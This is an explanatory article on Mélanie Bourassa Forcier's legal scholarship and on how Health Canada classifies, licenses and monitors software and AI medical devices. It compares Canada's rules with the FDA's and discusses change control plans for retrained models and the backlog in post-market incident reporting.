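# Mélanie Bourassa Forcier on Health Canada's regulation of AI medical devices

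## Her work and the Canadian rules it addresses

Mélanie Bourassa Forcier is a Quebec legal scholar who studies how new medical technologies, including software and artificial intelligence (AI), reach the market and how public health systems adopt them. In Canada, a program that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which puts it under the same federal law as a pacemaker. Health Canada, the federal health department, applies that law and decides which devices companies may sell. The provinces, which organise hospital care and pay most doctors, then decide whether the public system will use them.

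### Career and writings

She has a doctorate in pharmaceutical patent law from McGill University. She also has a master's degree in international health policy from the London School of Economics, concentrating in health economics, and another in biotechnology law from the Université de Montréal, according to CIRANO's *Mélanie Bourassa Forcier appointed Deputy Commissioner of Ethics and Regulations* (2020). CIRANO is a Montreal research centre that brings together universities, companies and the Quebec government. She has been a fellow there since 2010, leads its research theme on innovation and digital transformation, and has published most of her work on AI through the centre.

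She taught law at the Université de Sherbrooke for over a decade and directed master's programmes in health law there. She was still at Sherbrooke in May 2024, when CIRANO published *Private Residences for Seniors in Quebec*. Her CIRANO biography now lists her as a professor at the École nationale d'administration publique, Quebec's university for public administration.

The biography also lists two public roles that have ended. In May 2020 Quebec's cabinet appointed her for three years to the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, which studies the ethics of scientific and technical work. The government gave her seat to Daniel Weinstock of McGill in April 2024 (Gazette officielle du Québec, *Décret 718-2024*, 2024). In September 2020 she took charge of ethics and regulation as deputy to Quebec's Health and Welfare Commissioner, who assesses the health system's performance.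 A year later the Commissioner's office named Susan Usher as her successor (*Susan Usher est nommée commissaire adjointe aux politiques et à l'éthique*, 2021). CIRANO notes that she also co-wrote the first part of the Commissioner's report on the care of older people in the first wave of COVID-19. Older people living at home are a recurring subject in her work on technology.

The writings that bear on AI and devices run from 2018 to 2023.

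- *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Social Services* (2018) is a talk she gave at CIRANO on 19 November of that year. Her slides cover access to data, liability, market approval and intellectual property.
- Forcier, Gallois and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into health care through data access*, ask whether the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, could serve policymakers as a guide. Her co-authors were Hortense Gallois, Siobhan Mullan and Yann Joly.
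- Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina (2020), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, work through who would have to pay when an AI tool injures a patient. A shorter version for a medical readership, Forcier, Khoury and Vézina (2020), in *Liability issues for the use of artificial intelligence in health care*, keeps to tools that help physicians make decisions.
- Bourassa Forcier, Tourangeau and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction d'un télérobot en résidences privées*, examine the legal and organisational obstacles to putting a remote-controlled robot in the homes of older people. Gaëlle Feruzi and Mathieu Kiriakos were the other authors.
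- *Innovations en soins et services à domicile au Québec*, a CIRANO report of September 2023 with Maude Gauthier, Hugo Prévosto and Érika Scott, deals with the rules and governance arrangements that hold back new forms of home care.

Bourassa Forcier discusses device regulation as part of wider studies and has no treatise devoted to it. Her report in *Les résidences privées pour aînés (RPA) au Québec* (Bourassa Forcier, Dumont and Prévosto, 2024) is about housing for older people, not devices. Health Canada issued its main guidance on machine learning devices in February 2025, after everything on this list.

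### The Act and the Regulations

The federal rules are in two texts. One, the Food and Drugs Act, defines a device. The telerobot report quotes the definition, which covers any instrument, apparatus or similar article, including its parts and accessories, that someone makes, sells or presents for certain purposes, among them diagnosing, treating, mitigating or preventing a disease or its symptoms in humans or animals. The Act distinguishes devices from drugs by excluding products that achieve their purpose solely by pharmacological, immunological, metabolic or chemical means in or on the body.

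The definition depends on an article's purpose. It does not require a physical mechanism, and it covers an article that a company merely presents as fit for a medical use. Two programs with much the same code can therefore be classified differently if one company offers its program for diagnosis and the other does not. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues remark that people generally know that drugs need approval before sale, but fewer know that devices do too.

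The second text, the *Medical Devices Regulations*, sets out specific obligations under the statute for the sale, advertising and importation of devices. The federal cabinet made the regulations in May 1998, and the latest amendments in the Minister of Justice's December 2025 consolidation took effect on 31 May 2025. Sections 10 to 20 set safety and effectiveness requirements, and the labelling rules begin at section 21. Later sections require companies to keep distribution records, handle complaints, report incidents and carry out recalls. Separate parts cover custom-made devices, devices for clinical testing and devices for an urgent public health need, so a company can lawfully test an experimental device on patients before applying for a full licence.

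### The four classes

How much a company must show before it sells a device depends on the device's class. Schedule 1 of the Regulations contains the rules for assigning one, and where two rules point to different classes the higher class applies. There are four. (The telerobot report gives the range as I to V, which is a slip.)

| Class | Typical device | What must be in place before sale |
|---|---|---|
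| I (lowest risk) | Manual wheelchair | No device licence. The device must still meet the safety, effectiveness and labelling rules, and the company that sells it generally needs an establishment licence. |
| II | Contact lens for daily wear | A device licence. The manufacturer attests that it holds objective evidence of safety and effectiveness, and supplies a quality management certificate. |
| III | Hip implant | A device licence. The manufacturer supplies a summary of the studies it relies on, and the certificate. |
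| IV (highest risk) | Pacemaker | A device licence. The manufacturer supplies detailed information on the studies, a risk assessment and the certificate. |

For a software company, the large increase in requirements comes between Class I and Class II. Health Canada does not examine individual Class I products before sale. From Class II up, the company must apply for a licence, and before it can apply, an outside auditor must certify its quality management system, the documented procedures by which it designs, builds and checks its products. The Regulations call this auditor a registrar, and the Minister of Health must recognise it. A small firm that has never made a medical product may find the certificate harder to obtain than the rest of a Class II file.

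For Class II devices, Health Canada relies largely on the manufacturer's signed statement that the evidence exists. For Class III, its reviewers see a summary of that evidence, and for Class IV they see the studies in detail, including software validation studies if the device has software. Two AI products can therefore both be "licensed by Health Canada" after very different degrees of scrutiny.

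Health Canada issues device licences for products and establishment licences for businesses that import or sell them. A device licence permits the sale of a particular Class II, III or IV device, and the manufacturer must apply to amend it before making certain changes. Health Canada reviews establishment licences every year, but holding one does not show that Health Canada has assessed any product the business sells. For example, a company that imports another firm's pacemakers needs an establishment licence, and the manufacturer must hold a device licence for the pacemaker.

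### What Ottawa approves and what the provinces decide

Canada's constitution divides responsibility for health care between the federal government and the provinces, and a device licence covers only the federal requirements. Da Silva, Flood and Herder (2022), in *Regulation of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, describe the resulting web of rules as both complex and incomplete. Health Canada decides whether a device meets safety standards, and therefore whether companies may make, import and sell it. The provinces have the main authority over doctors and nurses, and they delegate part of it to professional colleges that set and enforce standards of practice.

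Federal law leaves a gap because Health Canada can regulate only devices sold in Canada, with an exception for some research. If a hospital builds an AI tool and uses it on its own patients for ordinary care, the tool does not go through federal review, though an identical product from a company might need a licence. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that Health Canada's mandate may need to be broader for this reason. The gap is more serious for software than for most devices because a hospital with patient records and a few programmers can build a predictive model far more easily than it could build a pacemaker.

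A licensed device may still go unused because no public plan pays for the work it involves. Torys' *Will AI replace my physician?*, a commentary from a Canadian law firm, urges provincial governments to consider new billing codes for AI tools so that Canada stays in line with other countries. Bourassa Forcier had raised the same concern in her 2018 slides. Under one heading, "mise en marché" (bringing to market), she placed Health Canada's approval and surveillance after sale next to public tenders and insurance coverage. She also set the importance of users' trust against the importance of delays. The slides give only headings, without the argument she presented with them, but the grouping indicates that, in her view, legal permission to sell a technology is not enough to bring it to market.

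The telerobot is a tablet on wheels that moves around a home, carries video calls and can collect readings from devices such as a blood pressure monitor. According to the report, it would probably need no licence from Health Canada, which would help bring it to market. But Quebec had no fee for doctors who reviewed the robot's readings, and the report warned that without one, few doctors would offer the service and the robot would lose all its appeal. It described nurses as best placed to review the readings.

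Quebec had also created a technical barrier. In 2020 its health ministry had certified eight record systems for doctors' offices, and most of these could not exchange data with one another. The authors therefore recommended that the robot's software be compatible with the system at the resident's own clinic. They also thought that Quebec's rules for the public health system would begin to apply once readings from a private residence reached a professional working in that system. A federal licence does not affect when those rules begin to apply.

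In their 2020 paper, Bourassa Forcier and colleagues found that provincial governments had also done little to bring care robots into public institutions or to encourage their use at home, for instance through financial incentives. They could point only to local initiatives, such as residences in Prince Edward Island that kept robot cats for company. They wanted governments to consider care robots seriously, given an ageing population and the aim of letting people stay at home for longer. These findings are six years old and concern robots, not diagnostic software.

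### Locked and adaptive models

A licence describes a product at a given moment, which suits locked models better than adaptive ones. A locked model stays the same in use until the manufacturer issues a new version. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data after people start using it.

A program that scores each spot on the lung in a chest scan for the likelihood of cancer could use a locked or an adaptive model. A locked model gives the same scan the same score in January and in June, in Montreal and in Halifax. An adaptive model retrains itself on each hospital's patients, so the June score may differ from the January one, and the two hospitals may in effect be running different programs. The change could be an improvement or an unnoticed loss of accuracy, and nobody could tell which from tests done before the sale.

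This is why Da Silva and colleagues thought that a licence based on evidence from the time of application might be of limited value for adaptive products. When they wrote in 2022, Health Canada had not approved any such device but was planning a route for them. A manufacturer can also ask for advance permission to make particular changes through a predetermined change control plan.

The sources define machine learning differently. Da Silva and colleagues define it as AI that adapts through its own operation. Health Canada uses the term more broadly. It has adopted the definitions of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, according to the law firm BLG (2025). Its term "machine learning-enabled medical device" covers any device that uses machine learning, in part or in whole, to achieve its medical purpose. Fasken's *Pre-Market Considerations for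 Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm bulletin on the February 2025 guidance, likewise describes machine learning as producing a model from data without explicit programming, so a device that no longer learns once it is on sale can still meet that description.

The 2020 liability paper also distinguishes "weak" AI, which it equates with machine learning, from "strong" AI, which it equates with deep learning and describes as creating its own data. This differs from usage in computer science, where deep learning is a kind of machine learning and "strong AI" usually means something much more ambitious. The paper's distinction is also different from the one between locked and adaptive models, because a deep-learning program for reading scans can be locked even if it is entirely opaque to the people who built it. Opacity makes it hard to explain why a program gave a particular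 answer. The concern with an adaptive program is that it may no longer be the one Health Canada reviewed.

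## Which software needs a licence, and in which class

A program needs a device licence only if it is a medical device in Class II or above. In her November 2018 talk, Bourassa Forcier quoted a rule from a Health Canada directive then under revision. The rule covered software that patients use at home to transmit readings from a device such as a blood pressure monitor or a glucose meter. All such software counted as a medical device, in Class I if it only transmitted and stored the readings and in Class II if it analysed them to help directly with diagnosis or treatment.

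Health Canada had made much the same distinction eight years earlier, in *Software Regulated as a Class I or Class II Medical Device* (2010). The department treats software as an "active device", meaning one powered by something other than gravity or the human body, because it runs on electricity. Rule 10(1) of the Regulations puts active diagnostic devices that image or monitor bodily processes in Class II. Health Canada applied that rule to software that analyses data, takes measurements or raises an alarm when a monitor's results leave a set range. It put software for viewing live data, as an accessory to the monitor, in Class I under Rule 12, which covers all other active devices.

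The revision took nearly two years. According to Torys' *Software as Medical Devices and Digital Health in Canada* (2018), Health Canada convened a scientific panel in January 2018 to advise on the scope of "software as a medical device", meaning software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. Health Canada published drafts for comment in January 2019 and the final guidance that December. The April 2022 telerobot report cites only the drafts.

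### The telerobot analysis

The robot came from François Michaud's engineering team at the Université de Sherbrooke. It has no arms or hands. A caregiver steers it from a second tablet or sends it to a room it has already mapped. Readings from connected devices appear on its screen, and the resident chooses whether to keep them. Ideally the readings would then go to the resident's electronic medical record, though the team had not yet decided how to store them.

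Bourassa Forcier and colleagues, following Health Canada's draft guidance, list two purposes that make software a medical device. One is to acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a measurement from a diagnostic or monitoring device. The other is to support or recommend decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. They do not say whether software must have both purposes. Health Canada's final guidance, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2019), joins the two with "or", so one is enough.

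They then turn to what Health Canada leaves out. Software with no direct effect on a person's diagnosis, treatment or care is outside the Regulations. So, in general, are programs for hospital administration, for appointments and calls, for healthy living and for keeping patient records. Decision-support software, which gives professionals or patients information for a medical decision, can also be exempt. The authors reproduce Health Canada's four conditions:

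- The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or results and signals from diagnostic or monitoring devices.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details or clinical guidelines.
- It only supports a professional, patient or caregiver in making a decision.
- It does not replace a professional's clinical judgement about a particular patient.

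The authors do not mention that software must meet all four conditions. Read literally, the condition on device signals would rule out the robot, because the robot takes readings from a blood pressure monitor. But the authors give an exception, in parentheses, for software that acquires data from devices only to display, store, transfer or convert it. Health Canada calls this software a medical device data system.

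The authors also rely on Health Canada's examples of unregulated software, which include electronic medical records and apps that let people with diabetes or another chronic illness log their measurements, follow trends and send the results to a professional. From the conditions and these examples, they conclude that the robot's software would very probably fall outside the definition of a device and need no licence.

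Software that only passes on data had therefore gone from Class I, under the rule quoted in 2018, to no class. The report's section on market entry does not mention the earlier rule. The change made little difference to licensing, since Class I products need no device licence either, but it removed the other Class I duties, including incident reports and recalls. If exempt software attaches a reading to the wrong patient, the Regulations do not oblige its maker to report the error.

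### Testing the conclusion

Health Canada's drafts included an example closer to the robot than any the paper cites. The Class II list in the *Draft Examples Document* (2019) includes software that takes blood pressure, heart rate or weight from connected devices and sends it to a professional for remote monitoring. The entry also covered software with real-time feedback and alerts, but did not require these features. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues describe the robot's home readings as a kind of telemonitoring, in which a physician follows a patient's data for diagnosis or treatment. Health Canada also specified in the *Draft Guidance Document* (2019) that data systems were not for "active patient monitoring". Based on the documents the paper used, its conclusion was much less secure than it suggests.

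The final guidance, which took effect on 18 December 2019, more than two years before their report, helps their case. In it, Health Canada dropped the sentence about active monitoring from its definition of a data system and stated that data-transfer software "does not qualify as a medical device". The authors worked from the draft and wrote only that it generally does not.

Health Canada revised its examples again in November 2022, seven months after the report, in *Logiciels à titre d'instruments médicaux* (2022). The Class II entry on remote monitoring now describes software that gives real-time feedback and alerts the clinician when a signal leaves its set range. Software that only transmits data no longer clearly fits that entry, though some doubt remains because the entry on data systems still contains a limit concerning active patient monitoring. The analogy with tracking apps is also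 weaker than the authors assumed, because in Health Canada's example of an exempt tracker, for people with prediabetes, the patient enters the data by hand, whereas the robot receives it from the monitor.

The authors were probably right about the robot as they described it, but the exception for data systems supports their view better than the comparison with tracking apps. A company could still lose that exception through its marketing, because Health Canada judges intended use from websites and promotional material as well as the manual. For Rule 10(1), it also defines monitoring broadly enough to include tracking and recording measurements. A company that advertised the robot as a way for clinics to monitor heart patients would find it hard to argue that it was only a data system.

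The 2019 guidance and its examples are still current. Both are on Health Canada's list *Guidance documents on medical devices*, which has entries as recent as October 2026 and includes no replacement for either. Guidance does not have the force of law. Health Canada warns that the four conditions are a starting point and that other factors may count. It has the final say if it disagrees with a manufacturer.

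### From device to class

When software is a medical device, its class depends mainly on how directly the information it provides affects care and how serious the patient's condition is. Health Canada combines these two factors in a chart adapted from the work of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

| What the software does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
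|---|---|---|---|
| Treats, diagnoses or guides the next step in care | Class III | Class II or III | Class I or II |
| Only informs | Class I or II | Class I or II | Class I or II |

If the chart allows Class II or III, the software is Class III under Rule 10(2) when a wrong result could lead to immediate danger. If the chart allows Class I or II, the software is Class II when it images or monitors a bodily process. Tests on samples such as blood or urine have separate rules.

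If the robot only receives blood pressure readings, displays them, stores them and forwards them to the clinic, its software is probably not a device and needs no licence. The blood pressure monitor is still a device.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a function that alerts a nurse when a reading falls outside a set range. The software would then closely match Health Canada's remote-monitoring example and belong in Class II, so the manufacturer would need a device licence. This applies even if the function uses a fixed threshold and no AI. Health Canada considers every function when it classifies a product, so adding one alert can make an otherwise exempt program subject to licensing.

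In a third version, the residents' blood pressure can fall dangerously within minutes, and the nurse depends on the robot to know when to act. A missed alert could kill someone, which points to Class III. Health Canada's nearest example is software that receives data from an implanted device and alerts a professional when the patient needs immediate help. The code could be the same as in the Class II version. Health Canada likewise puts an AI program that personalises mental health treatment in Class II for routine visits to a doctor's office and in Class III for hospital patients with severe psychiatric illness.

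The robot the authors described does not interpret readings, so they did not have to consider how the conditions apply to diagnostic AI. Programs that read scans automatically fail the conditions because they analyse medical images. Health Canada puts software that measures breast density in Class II and software that analyses scans for acute stroke in Class III. Programs that use other data may fail because nobody can check how they produce a recommendation. Under the final guidance, users should be able to review the basis for a recommendation and reach their own view. A calculator that works out a drug dose from the product label is exempt, since the user can verify the arithmetic. An algorithm that picks a treatment plan through calculations the doctor cannot examine is a Class II device.

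Another of Health Canada's examples is a program that uses a new algorithm to predict diabetes from data that patients type in. It takes no signal from a device, and Health Canada accepts that it only predicts risk and so does not replace clinical judgement. It is still a medical device because it gives the professional a possible diagnosis they could not otherwise have reached. Health Canada puts it in Class II, reasoning that a wrong prediction would not cause immediate danger.

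Chatbots, which Bourassa Forcier listed among her examples of health AI in 2018, fit the scheme less well. Health Canada exempts chat-based software that asks about symptoms and directs people to self-care, a pharmacy or emergency care. Yet its final guidance lists triage among the uses that "drive" clinical management, and software with such a use generally does not qualify for exemption. Health Canada does not explain why it treats these chatbots differently. A chatbot that wrongly recommends self-care to someone having a heart attack could do more harm than many Class II products.

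### How the FDA draws the line

Health Canada notes that it aligned the Canadian conditions, where feasible, with those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though Bourassa Forcier and colleagues do not compare the two. The American conditions come from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Those conditions therefore bind the FDA, while Health Canada can revise its own by issuing new guidance.

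Two of the American conditions are nearly the same as Canada's. Exempt software must not process medical images or certain signals and patterns, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. It must also let health professionals review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington. Covington adds that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance thought some of its limits had no basis in the statute.

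The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. Lawyers differ on how much changed. Cooley calls the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, though that assessment also covers new guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of an older document on software.

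The countries differ most clearly on software for patients. Canada's exemption can cover tools that support patients and family caregivers, but the American one covers only tools for health professionals. The FDA states that its existing digital health policies continue to apply to device software for patients or caregivers, and the training provider CITI Program describes decision support for them as "generally device territory". If the robot let a resident type in symptoms and showed the matching advice from a published guideline, with its source, Health Canada might well leave that function unregulated. In the United States it would generally be a device, although the FDA does not enforce every requirement against every device.

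The United States is now more lenient than Canada toward some software for health care professionals. The FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Such software is still legally a device. Health Canada's guidance has no equivalent policy, and the software would probably need a Canadian licence if its recommendation is meant to prompt action in the near term.

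The robot that alerts a nurse would probably be regulated in both countries. According to another National Law Review article, the FDA's 2026 guidance distinguishes a single, discrete measurement from a signal or pattern. Software that follows a resident's blood pressure for weeks seems closer to analysing a pattern, which would disqualify it from the American exemption. In Canada, an alert based on one reading from the connected monitor would probably be enough to put the software in Class II.

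## Software that changes after approval, and oversight once it is on sale

Bourassa Forcier has written little about what should happen to a device's licence when its software changes. Her 2018 slides pair approval with surveillance after sale, and weigh users' trust against delay, but only in headings. The 2020 liability paper has more on the technology. In it, Bourassa Forcier and colleagues imagine a robot told to fly by flapping its wings. When it fails with its wings at 90 degrees, it adjusts them. They call this deep learning, or "strong" AI, and worry that people can hardly anticipate how such a system will act on the data it collects, because its programmers do not control the analysis.

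Whether the robot keeps adjusting its wings after it is sold matters more for a device's licence than whether its AI is called "strong", and it can't be determined from that label.

### When a change needs approval

Whether a manufacturer must go back to Health Canada before changing its software depends on the device's class. A Class I product has no device licence to amend. For Classes III and IV, the manufacturer needs an amended licence before it sells a device with a "significant change". Health Canada explains this term in *Draft guidance on how to interpret ‘significant change’ of a medical device* (2024). The significant-change rule applies to a Class II device only if it works with a Class III or IV device and the change could affect the safety or effectiveness of the Class III or IV device.

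A Class II manufacturer must still apply before it changes the medical conditions, purposes or uses of a machine learning device. But it seems to follow that the maker of a Class II breast-density program could retrain its model and change its accuracy without applying first, as long as the program's purpose stayed the same.

For software in the higher classes, Health Canada treats a change as significant if it affects how the device performs its intended use, creates or alters a risk of significant harm, or calls for a new safeguard against such harm. Security patches and cosmetic changes usually do not count, as long as they have no other effect. In one of the department's examples, the developer of a phone app for detecting skin cancer updates the model's parameters, which changes the app's sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) and specificity (the share of harmless spots it correctly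 clears). Health Canada classes that update as significant.

The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is significant. If it decides that the change is not, it records the change in its quality system and, if the change affects information in the original application, reports it at the annual licence renewal.

Health Canada published the final version of this guidance on 31 March 2026. The certification organisation NSF says in *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026) that the department now interprets the rule more strictly, and that more changes to software, performance and cybersecurity may need an amendment. Manufacturers therefore have more reason to seek advance approval for their changes.

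### Retraining a lung-scan program

Suppose a company trained the lung-scan program on scans from Montreal and sells a locked version of it. Hospitals in Halifax use different scanners, and the program misses more cancers there, so the company retrains it with Halifax scans. Health Canada's closest example is the skin cancer app, which it discusses under the rules for Classes III and IV, so Class III is a reasonable assumption for the lung program.

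Without a predetermined change control plan, the company must apply for an amendment, because retraining changes how many cancers the program finds. It has to submit evidence on the new version and cannot sell it until Health Canada agrees. Meanwhile, the Halifax hospitals can keep using the weaker model or stop using the program.

With a plan, the company obtains approval for the retraining before it happens. Under the February 2025 guidance a plan has three parts, which Fasken lists as a change description, a change protocol and an impact assessment. Health Canada described their contents in detail in its September 2023 draft. For the lung program, they could look like this:

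- In the change description, the company states how the program performs now and the limits within which it must stay, for example that it must catch at least 90% of cancers. It lists retraining on scans from new hospitals as a planned change. It explains what will trigger the retraining, how often it will happen, who will do it and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- In the change protocol, the company explains how it will collect and label the new scans, test the retrained model, release it and monitor the results. It also describes how it would restore the old version if the new one did worse.
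- In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect and any consequences for other devices or for the way the hospital works.

Once Health Canada has authorised the plan, the company can retrain the model, run the promised tests and release the new version without an amendment. If the retrained model improves in Halifax but drops below 90% in Montreal, the plan does not cover the release. A plan also cannot cover a new medical purpose, so the company has to apply for an amendment if it wants the program to look for pneumonia as well.

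The plan saves time because Health Canada reviews the retraining method instead of each retrained model. But the department may not see the new model before doctors use it on patients. The company's own tests are the last check before release, so the quality of the protocol matters. For instance, a company that tested the new version only on Halifax scans would not notice the decline in Montreal.

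Health Canada also limits the purpose of plans, which it presents as a way to deal with a known risk, such as the loss of accuracy when patients, equipment or medical practice change. The Halifax problem fits that description well. A company that only wanted to release improvements faster would have to connect them to such a risk.

The draft also bears on user trust, which Bourassa Forcier mentioned in her slides. Health Canada suggests that the labelling should state that the device has a plan, how often to expect updates and how each update affects performance. A radiologist who has learned when to doubt one version needs to know when it has been updated.

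The current version of Health Canada's machine learning guidance is dated 1 April 2026. NSF describes the same mechanism in this version, under which changes within an authorised plan do not count as significant. A plan is therefore more useful to the maker of a Class III program than to the maker of a Class II program, who may not need an amendment for retraining anyway.

### The American rules on change plans

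The FDA's system is similar but has a firmer legal basis. In December 2022 Congress amended the US device statute so that a manufacturer with an approved plan needs no new submission for changes that follow it. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The 2023 draft of that guidance had the same basic design as Canada's. Under it, the manufacturer documents each planned change in its quality system, and the plan becomes part of the authorised device, according to AgencyIQ's *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada offer “guiding principles” for predetermined change control*.

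The resemblance is deliberate. In October 2023 the two regulators and their British counterpart issued joint principles, which Health Canada published as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. A company that sells the lung program in both countries could probably reuse much of one plan, but each regulator would have to approve the plan.

The difference in legal basis could matter later. Canadian plans depend on Health Canada's view that a change it has already authorised is not a "significant change" under the Regulations, and the department could narrow that view by revising its guidance. The FDA can change what a plan must contain, but only Congress can repeal the provision that allows plans.

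### Adaptive devices and the route Parliament created

So far the lung program has been locked, changing only when the company releases a new version. An adaptive version would retrain itself at each hospital. Health Canada's 2023 draft allowed for changes that the software makes automatically and for versions that differ between hospitals or even between patients, so a plan could in principle cover an adaptive model. The company would have to set the limits in advance and show that automatic checks would keep the model within them at every hospital, which is much harder than testing one new version before release.

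Health Canada had originally explored a separate route for adaptive devices. In 2019 Parliament amended the Food and Drugs Act to allow tailored requirements for "advanced therapeutic products", meaning products so new or complex that the ordinary regulations fit them badly. From November 2022 to March 2023 the department worked under these powers on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of new rules, which would have let adaptive devices update their models without repeated authorisations. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation, a federal body that paid $73,733 for the work, describes the results in *Adaptive machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

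The project was a "pre-experiment", and the results the Centre for Regulatory Innovation lists are all preparatory. Health Canada drafted guidance and a notice of intent, planned changes to its forms and procedures, and began the process of adding adaptive devices to the schedule of products eligible for the new route. It also found that it might be able to oversee these devices by reinterpreting the existing Regulations. The Centre says the project led to the February 2025 guidance, which applies the ordinary licensing rules. It does not report that Health Canada finished adding the devices to the schedule or ran the sandbox.

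It is unclear whether Health Canada has authorised any device that keeps learning in use. It had authorised none when Da Silva and colleagues wrote in 2022. The Centre names none authorised since then, but it was describing a policy project and had no reason to list products. A company can now seek a licence for such a device with a change plan, but this does not show that any has obtained one.

### Conditions, incident reports and recalls

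After a device goes on sale, Health Canada can attach terms and conditions to its licence. It has had this power since 1998, but for most of that time it could only require tests and their results. Since 1 January 2026, it can impose or amend a wider range of conditions at any point in a device's life, according to its *Guidance on terms and conditions for class II to IV medical devices*. For the lung program, it could ask for regular figures on accuracy or for data on patient groups that were scarce in the original studies.

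Health Canada can attach terms and conditions to any Class II, III or IV licence, whether or not the device has a change plan, although the law firm BLG's *Health Canada’s evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) lists them as an element of such a plan. The department gives the company up to ten calendar days to respond to a proposed condition, or less in an urgent case. The company can argue that the condition is not technically feasible or suggest an easier way to get the same information. Once a condition is in force, a company that ignores it risks suspension of its licence and prosecution, which can lead to fines or imprisonment.

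Companies must also report incidents and prepare periodic summary reports on their Class II to IV devices. If Health Canada believes a device may no longer meet the safety and effectiveness requirements, it can ask for an analysis of the problem. Hospitals have had to report device incidents themselves since December 2019.

Incident reports are less useful for diagnostic AI than for most equipment, because they depend on someone noticing a failure. Staff can see that an infusion pump has stopped. If the lung program starts missing one cancer in ten instead of one in twenty, each missed cancer looks like an ordinary error, and doctors may not discover it for months. Only someone who compares many results with later diagnoses would see the decline. Health Canada's 2023 draft asked manufacturers to consider describing how they would monitor performance after sale, which is weaker than a fixed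 duty to measure and report accuracy. A licence condition can create that duty for a particular device.

If the retrained lung program proved worse, the company could restore the earlier version fairly easily. In its draft guidance on significant changes, Health Canada does not count a change as significant if it is made solely to return a device to its most recently authorised specification. A newly retrained replacement might be a significant change, and the company would then need an amendment even if it was correcting a fault or carrying out a recall. If the company believes that the wait could cause immediate harm to patients, Health Canada tells it to get in touch at once to discuss another approach.

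### The 2026 evaluation of the device programme

These powers are useful only if Health Canada can process the information it receives, and its own auditors found serious problems with how it does so. Their report, *Évaluation du Programme des instruments médicaux de Santé Canada (2020-2021 à 2024-2025)* (2026), covers the five years to March 2025. The backlog of mandatory incident reports was 28,000 in 2020–21. Temporary staff reduced it to 11,000, but it grew again, and the auditors expected it to reach about 50,000 by the end of 2025–26.

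| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports processed on time (target 90%) | 31% | 29% | 15% |
| Spending before market entry | $28.6 million | $26.7 million | $24.1 million |
| Spending after market entry, health products branch | $3.6 million | $4.6 million | $3.7 million |
| Spending after market entry, enforcement branch | $23.7 million | $26.3 million | $26.0 million |

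The on-time figures are for reports that staff process wholly or partly by hand. They cover all kinds of devices, so they do not show how many reports concerned AI. Health Canada gives immediate attention to reports that involve death or other serious consequences, so the backlog does not mean that staff leave urgent cases unread. The backlog is more of a problem for detecting a gradual loss of accuracy, because the evidence may be many reports that each look minor.

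Staff told the auditors that post-market work lacked resources. The auditors replied that total spending on it had exceeded spending on pre-market work in each of the last two years. Both can be right, because most of the post-market money went to the branch that carries out inspections and enforcement. The health products branch, which processes the mandatory incident reports, spent only $3.7 million on post-market work in 2024–25.

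The fee system adds to the imbalance. Companies pay for licence reviews and receive a partial refund if Health Canada misses its deadline, but there is no refund for delays in handling incident reports, so managers give licence reviews priority. The health products branch refunded less than $44,000 for missed deadlines in five years.

Outdated software slowed the work further. Staff handled the mandatory reports in a system designed for drug side effects, so they had to enter much of the data by hand. Health Canada planned to move this work to its main device database by July 2026. The public database of incidents was so incomplete and out of date that some outside groups used the FDA's instead.

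The auditors were more favourable about AI. They credited the department with creating a digital health team, working with the American and British regulators, and using the broad wording of the existing Regulations to produce guidance quickly. But people they interviewed thought the same broad wording made it hard to classify new software consistently, and that amending the Regulations took too long. Some interviewees from outside the department were still proposing regulatory sandboxes years after the work on adaptive devices.

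The auditors also found that no single authority handled questions about a device's risk class after it went on sale. Inspectors sometimes find a device whose class may no longer fit because the device has changed since it was licensed, but the directorate that assigns classes does so only when it reviews an application. If the makers of a monitoring program gradually added functions that moved it from Class II to Class III, an inspector who noticed might have had nobody to give a prompt decision. Health Canada promised a framework for these cases by 30 December 2026.

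In a survey for the evaluation, 83% of respondents were satisfied with the department's work to ensure that devices meet the requirements. Most of the 774 people who completed the survey came from industry, so the result is weak evidence of what patients or doctors think.

### Delay and the standard of review

Da Silva, Flood and Herder argued in 2022 that surveillance after sale must not weaken the review that comes before it. Health Canada officially agrees. It states in its guidance that terms and conditions are not meant to make up for deficiencies in an application, and that a device must meet the safety and effectiveness requirements before it receives a licence.

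The line could blur in one of the department's own examples, in which a condition may require the final results of a clinical study when Health Canada based its licensing decision on "strong interim data". That can be reasonable if the interim results are convincing and patients need the device, but some of the evidence then arrives after sale, and the department must read it and act on it. Da Silva and colleagues' argument is stronger now than when they made it, because a regulator that processes 15% of incident reports on time is poorly placed to accept less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring later.

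Bourassa Forcier's point about delay also matters, partly for safety reasons. While an amendment for the lung program is pending, patients in Halifax may have their scans read by a model that the company knows is inferior. Her slides do not show how much delay she would accept for the sake of users' trust, or whether she was thinking of software updates.

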